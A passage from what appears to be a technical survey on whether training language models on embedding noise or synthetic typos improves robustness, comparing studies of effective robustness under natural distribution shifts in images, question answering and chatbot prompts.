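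SDBN also worked less well when models had to generate text, and here too the researchers went back to editing the input. In SDBN-p, GPT-5.2 writes several altered versions of each training example, and the model trains on whichever version gives the highest loss. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers to questions about a passage after Qwen2.5 7B trained on 200 examples:

| Training method | Clean | Keyboard typos | Doubled letters |
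|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 58.00 | 47.44 | 48.28 |
| NEFTune | 58.12 | 47.92 | 48.60 |
| FreeLB | 53.92 | 49.32 | 49.68 |
| Random word edits | 59.48 | 50.08 | 50.32 |
| SDBN-p | 72.84 | 69.04 | 69.52 |

NEFTune made almost no difference. FreeLB gained less than two points on noisy questions and lost four on clean ones, though on questions about tweets it raised LLaMA-2-7B's scores on both clean and noisy text by 5 to 9 points. With SDBN-p, keyboard typos lowered scores by 3.8 points instead of 10.6. Its 15-point gain on clean questions suggests that it also benefited from extra training material written by a much stronger model. Programs made all the typos in these tests, so the results don't show that even the text-based methods help with errors people make.

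### Embedding noise as a baseline on other tasks

Researchers now often use NEFTune as a baseline for methods that try to prevent overfitting. *Learning from the Undesirable* (Nam, Kim and Jeong, AAAI 2026) compares it with the paper's own method, LfU. LfU makes a temporary copy of the model slightly worse at its task, then trains the original model to keep its internal representations as close as possible to the copy's.

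They fine-tuned three base models and one instruction-tuned model, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, either on the GSM8K mathematics problems or on 3,000 mixed instructions. They then tested them on eleven tasks in four groups. Averaged over the four models, these are the changes in points compared with ordinary fine-tuning:

| Training data and method | Mathematics | Knowledge | Reasoning | Helpfulness |
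|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, NEFTune | +1.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| GSM8K, LfU | +1.8 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| Mixed instructions, NEFTune | +1.7 | 0.0 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| Mixed instructions, LfU | +4.1 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.9 |

NEFTune improved mathematics scores in all eight comparisons, by 0.2 to 3.3 points, but its average effect on the other groups of tests was close to zero. For models trained on GSM8K, those tests mainly measure whether the model keeps abilities it already had. Ordinary fine-tuning had hardly damaged those abilities, so adding noise could preserve little more.

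Nam and colleagues also had ChatGPT reword the GSM8K prompts in five ways. Models trained with LfU were more accurate on average than models trained with any of the baselines, including NEFTune, and their accuracy varied less between wordings. When the researchers added embedding noise as strong as NEFTune's to the input, LfU also gave more stable internal representations than NEFTune, even though NEFTune trains on such noise.

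### Imitation or regularization

SDBN helped most when training data were scarce, as expected of a regularizer. For BERT fine-tuned with LoRA on Banking77, it raised clean accuracy by 7.0 points with 5% of the training data, 2.3 points with 20% and 0.2 points with all of it. In Bishop's analysis, the penalty depends on the variance of the noise and not on its distribution. Yadav found the same for NEFTune. Gaussian noise, scaled down to the same average size as the uniform noise, gave a win rate of 64.98% on Alpaca, compared with 64.69% for uniform noise.

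NEFTune also made LLaMA-2-7B fit its training answers less closely, while the model's loss on a different set of instructions fell slightly. With ChatGPT as judge, NEFTune's advantage fell from 14.6 points after one pass through the training data to 14.3 after three and 10.7 after nine. This fits less well with the explanation that the noise mainly prevents memorization, since the advantage should then grow with more passes. Jain and colleagues say they have no conclusive explanation of why the method works.

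Even so, the evidence suggests that embedding noise works more as regularization than as an imitation of noisy text. It can help a model learn from a small dataset, and the better model then gets more answers right on noisy text too, but it hardly reduces the harm done by typos that break up tokens. Embedding noise does imitate real input when the model receives noisy vectors instead of text. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro, 2026) considers systems in which users protect their privacy by adding Gaussian noise to their embeddings before sending them to a model. In such a system, training on embedding noise prepares the model for the kind of noise it will receive in use.

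## Comparisons of many models on data from new sources

If training on noise makes a model less sensitive in general, it should also help with text from new sources that contains no added noise. Comparing two models is not enough to test this, because measuring effective robustness requires a trend fitted to many models. Researchers first collected results from that many models for images.

### The image study that set the method

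Taori and colleagues tested 204 classifiers that sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection, under 213 conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, such as blur, artificial fog and adversarial attacks. The natural ones used unaltered images from other sources, including a repeat of ImageNet's collection process (ImageNetV2), objects in varied scenes, and video frames.

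Among models without special training for robustness, accuracy on the standard test explained practically all of the variation in accuracy on the new images in ImageNetV2, and 83% to 95% of it on three other datasets of new images. Most models whose developers had tried to make them robust followed the same trend.

Robustness to synthetic changes did not predict robustness on new images well. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks.

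Robustness to some single corruptions was a better predictor. Models that coped well with altered brightness or Gaussian blur tended to do better on new datasets, but models trained on these corruptions had no substantial effective robustness there. A correlation across models can arise because something else, such as broader training data, improves both kinds of robustness. Training a model on a corruption doesn't supply that common cause. Similarly, language models that handle typos well may also do well on new sources, even if typos in their fine-tuning data caused neither strength.

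The main exception was training on larger and more diverse data. A model trained on a billion Instagram images was 1.5 points above the trend on the new datasets, and one trained on 11,000 categories instead of the usual 1,000 was 2.1 points above. However, a model trained on 300 million images was slightly below the trend. Even the best result on ImageNetV2 only narrowed the drop from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Models that Taori and colleagues trained on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet were less accurate but stayed on the trend, so more data from the same source may not be enough to raise a model above it.

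Synthetic training did help with one kind of natural shift: paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Combining two augmentation methods gave 11.2 points of effective robustness on these images. Renditions change an object's texture and colours but largely keep its shape, and the augmentation may have taught the model to rely on features like shape.

These results are only an analogy for text. Image noise can change each pixel slightly, whereas a typo replaces whole tokens. Most of the image classifiers also learned from ImageNet alone, while a fine-tuned language model has already trained on very broad data. It therefore starts with some of the data diversity that helped the image models, and can lose more robustness if fine-tuning is too narrow.

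### Over 350 question-answering models

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) applied the method to text in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. They tested over 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. All the models learned the task from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, except those used without any examples. The answer to each SQuAD question is a string of words in the passage. People score about 95 on F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer.

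The researchers then tested the models on 15 other datasets without further training. The passages included Amazon reviews, Reddit posts, newspaper articles, medical articles and film plots. Nearly all the models scored lower on these datasets than on SQuAD. The baseline trend comes from fully fine-tuned models with an added layer that marks where the answer begins and ends. The table compares the other ways of adapting a model with that trend.

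| How the model learned the task | Scores on new sources, given the SQuAD score |
|---|---|
| Added layer, few training examples | About as expected |
| FreeLB or R3F | About as expected |
| LoRA, adapters or prefix tuning | Similar to fine-tuning all the parameters in the same way |
| Fine-tuning to write the answer as text, few examples | Better than expected |
| One or four examples in the prompt, no fine-tuning | Better than expected |
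| No examples | Better than expected |

Architecture made no difference to robustness, and model size had little effect. Six versions of the same model trained with different random seeds had almost the same effective robustness.

Awadalla and colleagues come closest to testing noise training with FreeLB and R3F, which train a model to withstand disturbed embeddings. Neither method noticeably improved effective robustness. Both could still help on new sources, because a method that raises the SQuAD score should raise scores there by the usual amount.

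The experiment tested both methods only on encoder-only models such as BERT, with one group of settings for each method. If input noise worked mainly as a regularizer, one would expect the same result for it, but the experiment did not train any model on typos, missing words or other altered text. Nobody seems to have fine-tuned a current language model with and without typos in the training data and measured its effective robustness on new sources.

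Results varied across the 15 datasets, so an average over new sources can be a poor guide to any one of them. Scores barely dropped on new questions about Wikipedia, the source of SQuAD's passages. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with search results, higher SQuAD scores came with smaller gains than on other datasets, and most models without fine-tuning lost their advantage. On DROP, which requires some arithmetic, scores rose quickly once a model passed about 70 on SQuAD.

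### What fine-tuning does to robustness

The models that learned from examples in the prompt were more robust, but not more accurate on new sources. The best of them did about as well on those sources as the best fully fine-tuned model, which was more than ten points ahead on SQuAD. Part of fine-tuning's benefit was therefore specific to SQuAD, perhaps because the model learned what SQuAD's questions and answers typically look like. A model that receives no examples has no such advantage, which partly explains why it performs similarly on SQuAD and on new sources.

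Awadalla and colleagues also varied the number of training examples for several GPT-type models. As the number rose from 16 to 1,024, SQuAD scores improved but effective robustness fell. Effective robustness can fall even when a model improves on new data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after 16 examples a model scores 50 on SQuAD and 48 on new sources, where the trend predicts 40. After 1,024 examples it scores 80 on SQuAD and 65 on new sources, where the trend predicts 63. Its effective robustness has fallen from 8 points to 2, although its score on new sources has risen by 17 points.

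Image models show a similar pattern. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) found that models pretrained on large datasets had effective robustness partway through fine-tuning but lost it by the end.

How a model gives its answers may also matter. A model fine-tuned to write its answer as text uses a skill it learned in pretraining, while an added classifier layer has to be trained on the fine-tuning data. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) compared the two approaches by fine-tuning RoBERTa on 1,000 examples from each of five sentiment datasets and testing it on all five. The version that filled in a word in a prompt averaged 89.65%, about two points more than the version with an added classifier layer.

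All this evidence comes from older models. Awadalla and colleagues tested no models newer than 2022 and no instruction-tuned chat models, so the size of the effects could be quite different today.

### Harder data or a less robust model

A lower score on a new source may only mean that the new questions are harder. To separate the two explanations, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, calculated two drops:

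source drop = score on the old domain − score on the new domain

target drop = score of a model trained on the new domain − score on the new domain

Suppose a model scores 90 on its own domain and 75 on another, where a model trained on that other domain scores 70. The source drop, measured from the model's score on its own domain, is 15 points. The target drop, measured from the score of the model trained on the other domain, is −5. Training on the other domain would not have helped, so there is no loss of robustness for training on noise to repair.

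The researchers measured over 14,000 shifts between domains across 21 models and seven tasks. Large drops in score from the original domain to the new one mostly occurred when the new domain was harder. The scores in the table are averages over three domains per task. For GPT-4, a change of domain means the four examples in the prompt came from a different domain than the question.

| Task | Best fine-tuned model, same domain | New domain | GPT-4, same domain | New domain |
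|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 95.5 | 91.7 | 95.2 | 94.7 |
| Language inference | 91.0 | 89.0 | 87.0 | 86.0 |
| Sentiment about particular features | 74.4 | 47.2 | 51.0 | 47.9 |
| Questions about a passage | 83.7 | 83.5 | 71.0 | 71.1 |

As in the study by Awadalla and colleagues, the fine-tuned models' scores usually fell further but did not always end up lower. On sentiment about particular features, such as a laptop's battery, the fine-tuned model's score fell 27 points, which left it level with GPT-4's.

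How the researchers defined the domains may explain much of the difference between tasks. For questions about a passage, they divided SQuAD by topic, such as history or technology, and performance barely fell on a new topic. For sentiment about particular features, they combined datasets from separate projects, which may also differ in what their annotators counted as a feature. A new topic alone may therefore do much less harm than a new way of collecting and labelling the data, and training on typos would not teach a model different labelling rules.

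Models improved on both old and new domains when fine-tuned on more data. The performance gap between old and new domains narrowed on classification tasks but widened on text generation tasks. This partly agrees with the decline in effective robustness that Awadalla and colleagues found.

### Choosing synthetic changes more carefully

The weak correlations in the study by Taori and colleagues could mean that researchers had tested the wrong corruptions. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, looked for a better selection from 40 image corruptions. They trained a model on each corruption and measured how much this helped with each of the others. They then grouped corruptions with similar patterns into six categories, including blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions.

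They then built thousands of test sets and checked how well each predicted the accuracy that 21 models lost on five natural datasets. Test sets with six corruptions from two categories had an average correlation of 0.668, and those with six corruptions from six categories averaged 0.716. With three corruptions from every category, the correlation was 0.748, compared with 0.702 and 0.650 for two established benchmarks.

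Variety and balance therefore make a synthetic test slightly more informative. On ImageNetV2, however, the established benchmarks predicted better, with correlations of 0.857 and 0.920 against 0.785 for the varied, balanced test. All three figures are far above the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found for corruptions on the same dataset, probably mainly because Laugros and colleagues measured the plain drop in accuracy, while Taori and colleagues measured effective robustness. The two studies also used different models.

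An equivalent test for text would give equal weight to spelling, grammar, wording and layout, rather than covering ten kinds of typo. It might help a developer choose between models. It would not show that training on the same edits improves performance on new sources, because Laugros and colleagues measured how well a test predicts that performance across models, not how training affects it.

### Small changes to familiar text

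Natural variation can be much smaller than a change of source. Taori and colleagues tested whether classifiers gave consistent answers on neighbouring video frames that look almost the same to people. Adversarially trained models had 4.9 to 6.7 points of effective robustness, so the benefit of synthetic training carried over to natural variation. But among models with one common architecture, adversarial training made answers more consistent while lowering accuracy on the worst frames by 0.7 points on one video dataset and 8.5 on the other.

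Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, ran a comparable test on text. They replaced SQuAD's passages with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history and kept a question only if its answer still appeared in the passage. Most of the edits corrected the writing or added detail. Sixteen BERT-type models lost only 0.2% to 1.5% of their scores.

The researchers then built harder tests from edits that had made such models fail, and retrained six of the models with other edited passages added to the training data. On the harder test for the original version of SQuAD, DeBERTa's F1 rose from 78.5 to 81.5 on edited passages but fell from 92.5 to 91.8 on unedited ones. Two of the six models did worse on both kinds of passage. On the harder test for SQuAD's second version, all six improved on edited passages.

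Training on synthetic changes to characters and words also helped with these real edits, in some cases more than training on real edits did. This is the best evidence here that synthetic noise can help with natural variation beyond misspellings. However, the tests favour any retraining, because they consist of questions that earlier models got right before an edit and wrong after it. A retrained model that makes different mistakes will tend to lose points on the original passages and gain them on the edited ones. Wu and colleagues did not retrain any large language models, and the edited passages come from the same encyclopedia and cover the same subjects as the originals.

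### New users of a chatbot

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) is the largest recent study of natural shifts. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and two Qwen2.5 models on real English chatbot prompts from WildChat and the replies from OpenAI's models. They trained 81 models on prompts from particular periods, user groups or regions. They then tested each model on prompts from a later period, another group or another region, and GPT-4o compared its answers with those of a model trained on prompts that matched the test prompts.

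| What changed | Similarity of the prompts | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The MAUVE similarity score is 1 for identical distributions and averaged 0.96 for random samples of the same prompts. Losses grew as the time between training and testing increased.

These percentages are shares of comparisons lost, not drops in accuracy, so a model can lose 88% of its comparisons by giving answers that are each only slightly worse. The shift in prompts can't fully explain the losses, because prompts differed less between user groups than between periods, yet the change of user group led to twice as many losses. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often send the same template repeatedly, so the matching group's training data may have included near copies of some test prompts.

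The researchers also read 90 pairs of prompts to see what had changed. Later prompts were longer and gave more detailed instructions about format. Prompts from different regions reflected local culture, and some were in second-language English or mixed languages. Apart from the second-language English, little of this resembles what a noise program adds. The study did not test noise training, but its findings suggest that prompts from the users a model will serve would be more useful than artificial errors in prompts from other people.

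### Varied data as an alternative to noise

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) found in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* that the performance of pretrained models such as BERT dropped much less under realistic shifts in the data than that of earlier kinds of model. More diverse pretraining data could reduce the drop further, but larger models were not necessarily more robust.

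Variety in the fine-tuning data can matter just as much. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Every training prompt named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". When test prompts required the numbers 1 to 4 instead, the success rate fell close to zero as training went on.

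The models could still solve the puzzle. In a version where the prompt asked for numbers but the program accepted only the original words, success returned to roughly its usual level. The models had learned to ignore the instructions because the instructions had never varied.

The remedy was to name the moves with four random words in each training example and explain those names in the prompt. The models then followed new names at test time and did about as well as before on the original task. The same approach worked on a card game in which the values of the face cards varied.

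Noise training would probably not have solved this problem. It changes the prompt but keeps the answer the same, which teaches a model that the change doesn't matter. If every prompt misspelled "up" but still expected "up" as the answer, the model could go on ignoring the instruction. Varying the names changes the correct answer too, so the model has to read the prompt. A developer may therefore need both methods. Lin and colleagues tested only two games, and the benefit may be smaller for a model fine-tuned on a broad mixture of requests.

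### Staying close to the base model

If fine-tuning on narrow data reduces robustness, another option is to limit how much fine-tuning changes the model. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) restricts how far the model's behaviour can drift during training. In tests on mathematics, human values and tasks with images, it matched ordinary fine-tuning on the training domain and beat it on others. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) penalizes certain changes to the pretrained parameters and also reports a better balance between old and new domains after training on mathematics.

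Limiting how much fine-tuning changes a model doesn't always help, as the question-answering results for LoRA and adapters show. On five language tasks, the method in *SAFT* (2024) consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning on new data, and it beat LoRA on four of the five. Which changes a method prevents may matter more than how many parameters it trains. In the Sokoban experiments, keeping the model close to its base version helped with new instructions, but less than varied prompts did.

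*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that adding harmless examples written by the model itself to the training data helps preserve its existing abilities, while training on another model's outputs can damage them. Training on narrow data can also cause losses that a test on the target task would miss. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), a model fine-tuned on short answers from the quiz show *Family Feud* became noticeably worse at writing stories and jokes, while another model, trained to answer opinion polls with a single letter, changed little.

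Image experiments suggest that such losses are not inevitable. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that robustness to new kinds of image rose early in fine-tuning, levelled off, and declined only slightly after the model had finished learning the task. Nearly all the fine-tuning methods tested gave similar results. Models fine-tuned on photographs, the data closest to their pretraining, were less robust than models fine-tuned on sketches or infographics, so the choice of data mattered more than the method.
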